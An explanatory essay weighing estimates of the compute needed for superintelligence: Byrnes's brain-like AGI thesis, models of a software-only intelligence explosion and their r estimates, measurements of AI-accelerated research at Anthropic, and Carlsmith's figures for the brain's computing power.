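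Byrnes only partly accepts the argument that AI should need much less computation than the brain because evolution never selected anyone for writing software or doing physics. Leaving out smell and other abilities an AI scientist wouldn't need might halve the computation needed, and a design better suited to science might reduce it further, though he doesn't know by how much. But when people propose other ways to organise intelligence, he usually finds that the brain already uses them or does something better.

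In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, put the argument about evolution more strongly, though he is a leading critic of the idea that AI will improve suddenly. People once thought that chess drew on all of a player's intelligence, but a program can play far better than any human with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. Christiano thought that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knew how much better. He found it conceivable that an AI only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would far outperform humans at both.

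Byrnes roughly checked the chess comparison. The network in a program like AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses (connections between neurons). This compares only the sizes of the two networks. AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 positions a second, so it did far more arithmetic than its parameter count suggests. Still, a phone could play at grandmaster level by 2009, so Christiano's broader point about chess holds. It is much less clear that science resembles chess, which has a few fixed rules and allows unlimited practice games.

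Yudkowsky argues from history that replacing an algorithm often gains far more than improving it. For a long time, neural networks were only a few layers deep because the signals that adjust the parameters exploded or faded in deeper ones, and more compute didn't help. Yudkowsky credits a 2006 training method with starting the work that overcame this problem. He also doubts that training huge networks, as developers do today, is the most efficient route to intelligence. Ngo replied that neural networks seemed to have improved fairly continuously over decades, and he did not expect another shift of that size.

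Byrnes adds that different algorithms already follow different scaling curves, so today's curves may not apply to a new kind of algorithm. In the 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, transformers followed a clearly different curve from LSTMs, an older type of network. As evidence that people learn differently from language models, Byrnes points to deaf children in Nicaragua who created a grammatical sign language although nobody had taught them one. A language model trained only on ungrammatical text would presumably never start writing grammatical sentences. This is good evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show how much compute a chip would need to learn as the brain does.

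One objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone would already have found such an algorithm if it existed. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that could have come many years earlier, though wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin are arguably examples. He also argues that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers with a million-dollar prize, might be simple and still be very hard to find.

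Researchers proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026. That fits Byrnes's point that long failure doesn't make a discovery impossible, but it casts doubt on his prediction that language models would help find the new algorithm only as a search engine or a programming library would. Models that help settle famous open problems could plausibly do much more. Byrnes has said he might not care if they did, because his concern is what happens after the discovery.

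### From modest ability to superintelligence

Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to look unimportant until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years of calendar time. By his reading, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario based on language models.

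The difference comes from how the systems learn. A language model imitates people, so it becomes useful early. Byrnes's brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding without imitating people, as AlphaZero did in board games, so most of the difficulty would come before it could do anything people would pay for. More training and a little more work would then take it past human level. Its developers could also enlarge it, speed it up, copy it and merge what the copies had learned. Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes doesn't rely much on AI improving its own design, because he thinks an AI that could do that well would already be extremely capable at everything else.

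Greenblatt replies that someone will have a weak, inefficient version of the algorithm before anyone has a good one. This early version might need a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime of thinking to match the best experts, and developers might combine it with a language model. Greenblatt expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

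Greenblatt also doubts that passing human level takes so little compute. Chess and Go programs took many years to go from ordinary players' level to beating the champions. Using data on a version of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play, he estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. This is an improvement of about 5.5 standard deviations on the scale of human players. For AI in general, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take about 40,000 times as much compute. If one gaming card could train a human-level system, training a strongly superhuman one might then need tens of thousands of cards.

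Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle kept an already impressive system short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. If researchers got stuck, he argues, they could draw on about 100,000 neuroscience papers that describe the brain's tricks in detail. Greenblatt thinks such rapid progress is possible but unlikely. He says the obstacle is the slow work of making a wasteful algorithm efficient.

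Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that even this work would go quickly. He thinks the core learning methods of language models have improved in efficiency by less than a factor of ten since the transformer arrived, which suggests to him that researchers get close to the limit of a new method fairly fast. A brain-like system would also take little computing power to train, so researchers could test changes more often. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the low figure, since it traces less than a tenfold gain at small scale to the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. But the same result also counts against the idea of a basement superintelligence, because it means that a decade of inventions did little for people with small computers.

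Byrnes and Greenblatt may disagree less about hardware than they seem to. If training the first version took a thousand times the compute that Byrnes expects, it would take 2×10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4 took. Colossus 2 could do that in about six hours at a third of its peak speed. Byrnes thinks the discoverers would probably try to reach human level on whatever machines they had before adapting the method to a giant cluster. Greenblatt points out that the data centres built for language models would still exist, so people could scale up a promising method quickly. Either way, a very low minimum is weak evidence of how much compute the first system would use, unless the discoverers get near that minimum before anyone with a big cluster joins in.

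### What language models have achieved without it

Language models have come much further by scale and later training than either Yudkowsky or Byrnes expected. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that a GPT-5 with GPT-3's design, but more layers and more training, would write correct science papers. Ngo predicted that systems without deep general intelligence would master mathematics, as they had Go. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was easier for such systems than science, but noted that they had not yet mastered it. Ngo's prediction now looks good. Yudkowsky's prediction was about a model that was simply larger, though, and today's models also owe a lot to later training and long reasoning.

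Byrnes wrote in 2025 that the power of language models comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which limits them to existing human knowledge. A proof that no human had found goes beyond that limit, so his claim was too strong, at least for subjects in which a computer can check the answer. A reader commenting on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* similarly objected that Byrnes's measure of efficiency leaves out the gains in advanced mathematics and programming that came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Byrnes had considered this kind of training and still expected language models never to reach superintelligence.

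The missing piece might also be fairly small. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suggested that AGI would be "extra stuff stapled to an LLM". Language models have nothing equivalent to those structures, so the reader saw no reason to think that the crucial difference was in the cortex. If so, Byrnes could be right that something is missing but wrong about how much compute is needed, because the finished system would include a language model, which takes a lot of compute to train.

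Scott Alexander asks in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) how new a "new paradigm" has to be. He lists landmarks from the neural networks of the 1950s to the transformer in 2017 and models that reason at length in 2024. Another advance on the scale of reasoning models could leave nearly all of today's methods and clusters in use, but Byrnes's argument requires one that replaces the learning algorithm itself.

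### What would count against Byrnes

Byrnes's standard for AGI is the ability to do open-ended work. He wrote in 2025 that no current AI could come close to writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, and he expects that language models never will. A language model that did this, or that reached superintelligence, would refute him. Mathematical proofs by language models are weaker evidence against his view, because somebody has already stated the problem and a computer can check the solution, whereas a founder has to decide what to work on and may not learn for years whether the decision was right.

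The sudden jump is harder to test in advance. Until the new algorithm is discovered, Byrnes expects only obscure research on toy models that does nothing useful, and people who reject his view would expect the same. In 2025 he thought the discovery was probably 5 to 25 years away, so another decade without it would barely weaken his case. His case would be much weaker if a brain-like system earned money for several years while it slowly improved, or if it needed one of the world's largest clusters to reach human level and engineers then spent years failing to get it to run on much less hardware.

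## The case that existing chips are enough once AI does the research

Some researchers think that compute will matter much less once AI can do AI research as well as people do. They include Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. They expect that building such an AI will take very large training runs, but that it could then improve AI software so quickly that the chips already in place might be enough for superintelligence. This scenario, in which AI doing AI research accelerates progress while the stock of chips stays about fixed, is usually called a software-only intelligence explosion. If it happens, superintelligence will need roughly as much compute as the first good automated researcher.

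### The feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Davidson, begins with an AI that can handle the whole development cycle, from choosing a research question to testing the next system. The developer needs a giant cluster to train this AI and can then use the same cluster to run a great many copies of it.

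*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers OpenAI's existing chips could run. OpenAI has enough inference compute to produce about 10^13 tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens each in runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. The leading companies employ thousands. The true number could be ten times higher or lower than 20 million, and the estimate assumes that an expert-level model needs no more compute to run than present ones.

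The AI copies look for better network designs, training methods, data and tools. Each improvement lets the same chips run more copies or train a more capable model, and the developer can use the improved system almost immediately. Better chips would also speed up research, but designing them and building the factories to make them takes years. Software that is a hundred times as efficient could give a developer a hundred times as much effective compute without paying for a larger training run.

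This is also how *AI 2027* can have a quick transition from the first automated researchers to superintelligence even though, as Byrnes reads it, the transition takes millions of person-years of research. If the work divided perfectly, 20 million researchers would do a million person-years of it in 18 days. In practice it would take longer, because researchers duplicate each other's work and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

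Diminishing returns work against the loop. Developers have already found some of the easiest improvements, such as deleting duplicate pages from the training text and balancing model size against the amount of text, and each new improvement usually takes more work than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

### When progress accelerates

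Researchers summarise this balance in a number called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research done so far, measured for example in researcher-years. Write S for software efficiency and H for cumulative effort, and choose units so that both start at 1. Then

S = H^r

For S to double, H must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If r is 1 and the first doubling took 1,000 researcher-years, the next takes 2,000 and the one after that 4,000.

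Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many researchers, so the work gets done twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is the growth in the work divided by the growth in speed:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows.

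The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. Fifteen doublings come close to the 40,000-fold increase in compute that Greenblatt thought AI might need to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman ability.

| r | Time for ten doublings (1,000-fold) | Time for fifteen doublings (33,000-fold) |
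|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20 months | 21 months |
| 1 | 3.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.7 | 20 years | 92 years |

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and all the doubling times add up to about 4.8 times the first. Unlimited doublings would therefore fit into 22 months, which is impossible. Chips run at a finite speed, researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and every task takes some minimum amount of computation. As software approaches that minimum, r must fall below 1 and progress must slow.

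How far software can improve before it reaches its limit matters in practice, and Davidson and Houlden model this distance as a separate quantity in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Byrnes's estimates imply that the distance is long. Grok 4 took about 25,000 times the training compute that he guessed a human-level system could need, which leaves room for more than fourteen doublings of software efficiency. Someone who thinks Byrnes is right about the minimum should therefore find a long software explosion easier to believe, even if nobody finds his brain-like algorithm first.

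The value of r also doesn't determine how fast progress is when the loop starts. Davidson and Houlden treat the initial speed-up from automation as a separate quantity. If the arrival of millions of automated researchers immediately made software progress ten times as fast, ten doublings at r = 0.7 would take about two years instead of 20. An r below 1 rules out sustained acceleration, so progress would slow throughout, but AI would still change enormously in those two years.

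Training time could undermine the accelerating case. At r = 1.5, the tenth doubling takes 17 days, but a large training run can now take three months or more. If developers used all their efficiency gains to shorten training, a three-month run would take about four hours after nine doublings, but it would only reproduce the original model. To make progress, they would have to divide the gains between faster training and better models, or keep improving one model after its main training run. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

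### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If both have grown exponentially for some time, the ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research inputs. Eth and Davidson did this for several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers as the input, and found that software had probably improved faster than the research workforce grew. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later made estimates for three subfields of AI, and Ege Erdil and colleagues made one for computer chess.

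| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The data on research effort are also crude. Ho and Whitfill counted the distinct authors who had published papers in each field. A narrow definition of the field leaves out people elsewhere whose ideas helped, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing, so the count could be too low or too high.

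Chan and colleagues used the average of Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how fast a fully automated loop would accelerate. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and within about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

That calculation generously assumes that the speed of discovery is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power of 1.40. Doubling the researchers would then make discovery 2.6 times as fast, although people who work on the same problems at the same time usually get in each other's way. With a power of 1 and the same r, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. The difference is modest compared with the uncertainty about r.

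*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is the broadest recent review of the evidence. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Davidson is also an author, so the review isn't an independent check on Forethought's argument. It concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but that the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would.

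This case has less evidence about other obstacles. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. Models can generate their own practice problems in mathematics and programming and check the answers. AI research is partly like this, because an agent can change a training program and measure the result. Biology, however, often requires slow and expensive physical experiments. An explosion might therefore produce a system far better than people at AI research, mathematics and programming long before one far better at nearly everything.

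### Cheaper researchers and better researchers

The simple model treats many mediocre researchers as equivalent to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects this assumption because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

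Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of which must be done. Better software can increase the share of tasks AI can do, which Tadepalli calls capability, and it can let the same chips do more work on the tasks AI already does, which is efficiency. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks very quickly and then waits for the people doing the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour must cover more and more tasks, and total output stops growing. Sustained acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, so each has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

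Tadepalli's main evidence on efficiency is the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of better hardware, the compute needed fell about 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli pooled this with three lower estimates to get about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency therefore doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of research staff, which means it is improving barely fast enough.

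The capability estimate starts from METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli used the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs a human. Software accounts for an estimated 46% of the growth in horizons, and more training compute accounts for the rest. After adjusting for the fact that research tasks are poor substitutes for one another, Tadepalli got a capability return of 3.45, well above 1.

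Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the plausible ranges, and in 49% of them both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the ranges cover only the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from a period when people did most of the research.

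The finding that efficiency has the lower of the two returns is more robust, since it held in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements of how quickly models come to need less computing power to run could settle more of the dispute than better data on any other input to the model.

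In Tadepalli's model, AI never fully automates research, and an AI that chooses research directions better than any human counts only as more efficient at that task. The AI Futures Project expects such superhuman judgement to drive much of the acceleration, so its forecast could be right even if Tadepalli's efficiency return is somewhat below 1. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

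### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as one of several that would let the public follow AI development inside the leading companies. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did.

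"Led" means the AI did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the measured work, but it did none of it fully autonomously. The ratings come from Anthropic's own model, which could be systematically biased, though that bias would have to grow quickly to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

The share of work that AI leads doesn't show how much faster the work goes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the speedup more directly. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that the company's scores on a combined capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since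 October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

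For overall progress to double, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that growth in training compute also contributes to progress and has not sped up, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, researchers' labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. In April, Greenblatt had guessed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold speed-up would be enough to double progress.

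In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), however, Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to give its faster researchers more compute for experiments, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

These findings are good evidence that AI speeds up AI research. They are much weaker evidence that the improved AI can keep the acceleration going without more chips, because Anthropic's supply of chips kept growing. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains are not yet large enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

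### Estimates of r come from years of growing compute

The estimates of r have the same weakness. An explosion on existing chips would happen with compute roughly fixed, but the estimates use data from years when the training compute of leading models was growing about fivefold a year. Some improvements, including the transformer, increase efficiency more at larger scales, so when a developer finds one and then trains with far more compute, the measured gain comes partly from the extra compute. AI researchers also had more compute for experiments each year, so some of the discoveries credited to a growing workforce may have come from running more experiments.

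A moderate correction could reverse the conclusion. If efficiency would have grown half as fast with compute held fixed, even Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.95, and Tadepalli's efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.5. One of the four estimates Tadepalli pooled, from Gundlach and colleagues, counts only gains that don't depend on scale. That estimate is about 9% a year, which on its own would give an r of about 0.1.

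Davidson accepts the direction of this correction but argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that it is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure their progress. The true value of r could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out gains from training after pretraining and from better tools for using models. They may also underestimate the value of more capable AI, if one brilliant researcher can make discoveries that no number of ordinary ones would.

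Whatever the value of r, these models may also not hold during an explosion. Economists developed them for industries in which technology improved by a few per cent a year, and have tested them mainly at such rates. In an explosion, efficiency would double in months or weeks and the research workforce would number in the millions.

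## What the human brain shows about the compute intelligence needs

The human brain is the only machine we know of that has the full range of human abilities. *Hostages* (2026), a paper that compares brains with artificial networks, says the brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on roughly 20 watts. So 20 watts can be enough for general intelligence, at least in a machine made of living cells. This doesn't prove that a computer could achieve it on the same power, or that anyone could write the software.

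Researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does. The minimum needed could be far lower. Joe Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares the problem to planning a bridge. Counting the bricks in an old bridge may show that 100,000 are enough, but not whether half as many would do.

### Carlsmith's estimate

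Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He relies most on the mechanistic method, which estimates the FLOP/s needed to reproduce the signals brain cells send one another. Events inside a cell affect the brain's performance only if they change those signals, so a model can leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

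A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses and makes the neurons on the other side more or less likely to fire. The main calculation is

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

Low end: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

High end: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

Most counts of synapses fall between 10^14 and 10^15. Firing rates are lower than many older estimates, which often assumed 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith gives most weight to the brain's energy budget. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

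One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike only adds the synapse's strength, a fixed amount, to the next neuron's voltage. The allowance of 100 FLOP covers more complicated models, including one that takes 40 FLOP to track how a spike's effect changes over time.

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10^11 neurons again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so the total stays in the same range. Learning plausibly fits within that range too, though Carlsmith is less sure of this. Other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, are mostly slower or less precise.

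The range could still be too low or too high. A simulation that updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives, makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, and each update may take several FLOP. One artificial network that closely imitates a single neuron takes so much computation that imitating the whole brain this way might need 10^21 FLOP/s. On the other hand, neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so a model might not have to represent each one.

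Neuroscience can't yet settle how much computing power intelligence needs. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and change any part of it, but still couldn't work out how it processes information.

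The other three methods serve mainly as checks. The functional method starts with the computing power a machine needs to roughly do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. For example, an image classifier running ten times a second uses about 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, and that the brain devotes between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its capacity to the task. That gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

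The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase about 7×10^21 bits a second, and an ordinary FLOP erases at least one. The communication method compares how much information brains and computers can move around. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of the work, Carlsmith gives these results:

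| Method | Basis | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Synapses, spikes and neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Simple edge and motion detection in the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Artificial networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3×10^17 |
| Limit | Energy needed to erase bits | At most about 7×10^21 |
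| Communication | Traffic between neurons | 10^16 to 3×10^17 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is below 10%. He guesses that 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough for synapses. In that format, a single H100 exceeds 10^15 FLOP/s, and the Colossus 2 site has a peak of about 3×10^21. Carlsmith's odds therefore imply a better than 90% chance that this one site already has the raw speed to run a human-level mind.

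This estimate counts against Stiefel and Coggan's claim that energy rules out superintelligence on present kinds of chip. It supports both the view that a small computer could be enough and the view that existing chips are enough. It doesn't bear on whether finding or training such a system will take enormous compute, because it covers only running one.

Later papers have not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same figure and raises it about 30-fold on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and explains that there is no standard figure because people disagree about which brain events to count as operations. Including the processing in neurons' input branches, and then the slower chemical signals, raises the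 total by orders of magnitude.

Assumptions about firing rates matter just as much. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gets 8.6×10^16 to 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s from one calculation and 6.2×10^18 from another. The first calculation assumes neurons fire as fast as they physically can, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. With Carlsmith's average rates, it would give roughly 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. The maximum rate makes sense only for a machine that must recompute every neuron at every moment.

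### Byrnes's lower figure

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes takes Carlsmith's formula and lowers each number. He uses 10^14 synapses, because 10^15 seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from a calculation that treated all neurons like the well-connected pyramidal cells of the cortex. He also thinks the average synapse receives closer to 0.1 spikes a second than 1. That gives 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses each second. He counts one FLOP for each spike, partly because one published model of these synapses needs little more than logical ANDs and ORs. The total is at most 10^14 FLOP/s.

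The RTX 4090 in Byrnes's gaming PC performs 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s, slightly less than 10^14, but he considers 10^14 a very conservative upper bound. A programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for the chip instead of imitating neurons. Byrnes guesses that this might reduce the compute needed by another factor of 100, though he acknowledges that he gives no justification for that number.

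Byrnes illustrates the point with old video games. One programmer struggled to make an exact software imitation of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console that ran at 3 megahertz, run in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC. Looser imitations ran the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The exact imitation needed more than a hundred times the processor speed. But the programmers who wrote the looser ones could find out what the console's parts were for, and nobody can yet do that for most of the brain.

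Even without the extra factor of 100, Byrnes's figure is only ten times lower than Carlsmith's. A dozen RTX 4090s would reach 10^15 FLOP/s. A small computer could therefore be fast enough even if some of Byrnes's adjustments are wrong, but memory is more of a problem.

### How much the brain remembers

If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stored one byte, a copy of its memory would take 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times what an RTX 4090 holds. Byrnes argues that an adult has learned far less, at most about 100 billion bits (roughly 10 gigabytes), which works out to a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

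Byrnes reaches his estimate by comparing people with GPT-3. He guesses that developers could compress GPT-3 to 100 gigabytes, and that it would still hold a hundred times as much vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge as any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up 1 gigabyte. At least a tenth of the cortex seems to store it, so the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 gigabytes, and Byrnes suspects that even this is too much.

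According to Byrnes, the brain needs so many synapses for so little information because synapses also do the computing. If a thousand different calculations use the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses to represent it, while a computer can store the fact once. The visual cortex, for instance, seems to learn to detect edges separately for each small part of the visual field.

The RTX 4090 could also read the memory fast enough. It can fetch 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second. People often need a reminder before they recall something, which suggests that the brain doesn't use most of its memories in any one thought.

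Byrnes later raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes because of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books alone might take 3 gigabytes or more. Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his odds, but 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. A gaming PC would have to keep most of the data in slower memory and fetch it as needed, which works only if most knowledge really is unused at any given moment.

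He also concedes that he confused how much useful information a brain has stored with how much it can store. A learner may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely hypotheses until evidence favours one. That matters because Byrnes expects a real AGI to keep learning while it works. He guesses that under 1% of the brain's activity involves tracking such hypotheses, but he has no measurement to support the figure.

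The comparison with GPT-3 has a deeper weakness, which a commenter on the essay pointed out. It assumes that a language model of that time already stored everything human-level language ability requires, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Later models are much better with language, but developers changed their size, data and training together, so we can't tell from the improvement how much storage was necessary.

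### Cannell's objections

Cannell accepts that the brain performs something like 10^14 synaptic operations a second, but he argues that one graphics card could not do the same work, because the card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. Each neuron in the brain connects to only a few of those around it, and most neurons are silent at any moment, so a card that treats the network as a full grid spends nearly all its time multiplying by zero. By Cannell's estimate, filling in the missing connections turns 10^14 synapses into 10^15, and the hardware must process them all about 100 times a second. That takes 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 1,200 RTX 4090s at the speed Byrnes uses.

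Memory bandwidth is the other obstacle. Running a single mind requires reading about one byte from memory for each operation, so 10^14 operations a second require 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can read 10^12 bytes a second, so running one mind would take about a hundred cards even if every operation they performed were useful.

*Brain Efficiency*, an essay by Cannell, argues that memory is also a constraint. A single GPU from 2021 was fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed, so the network would have to be spread over about 1,000 GPUs. Those GPUs could run about 1,000 copies of the network at once, because a chip that has fetched a synapse's strength from memory can use it for many copies. Each copy would take only about one GPU's worth of compute, but running even one would require about 1,000 GPUs.

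Byrnes replies that the machine only has to store what the brain knows, not the strength of every synapse. Cannell answers that compact storage usually requires extra computation. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but a program must run the whole network to compute a single point. With a larger, well-indexed file, the program could look the point up. The brain may use so many synapses because they reduce the computation it has to do.

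Byrnes checks this against GPT-3 and finds no sign of the saving. By his count, one pass forwards and backwards through GPT-3 takes 3×10^11 FLOP. The tenth of the cortex that handles similar material would use ten times as much in the third of a second a thought might take. With Cannell's figures, the two amounts are closer to equal. Both results are weak evidence, because nobody knows whether one pass through GPT-3 achieves as much as a human thought.

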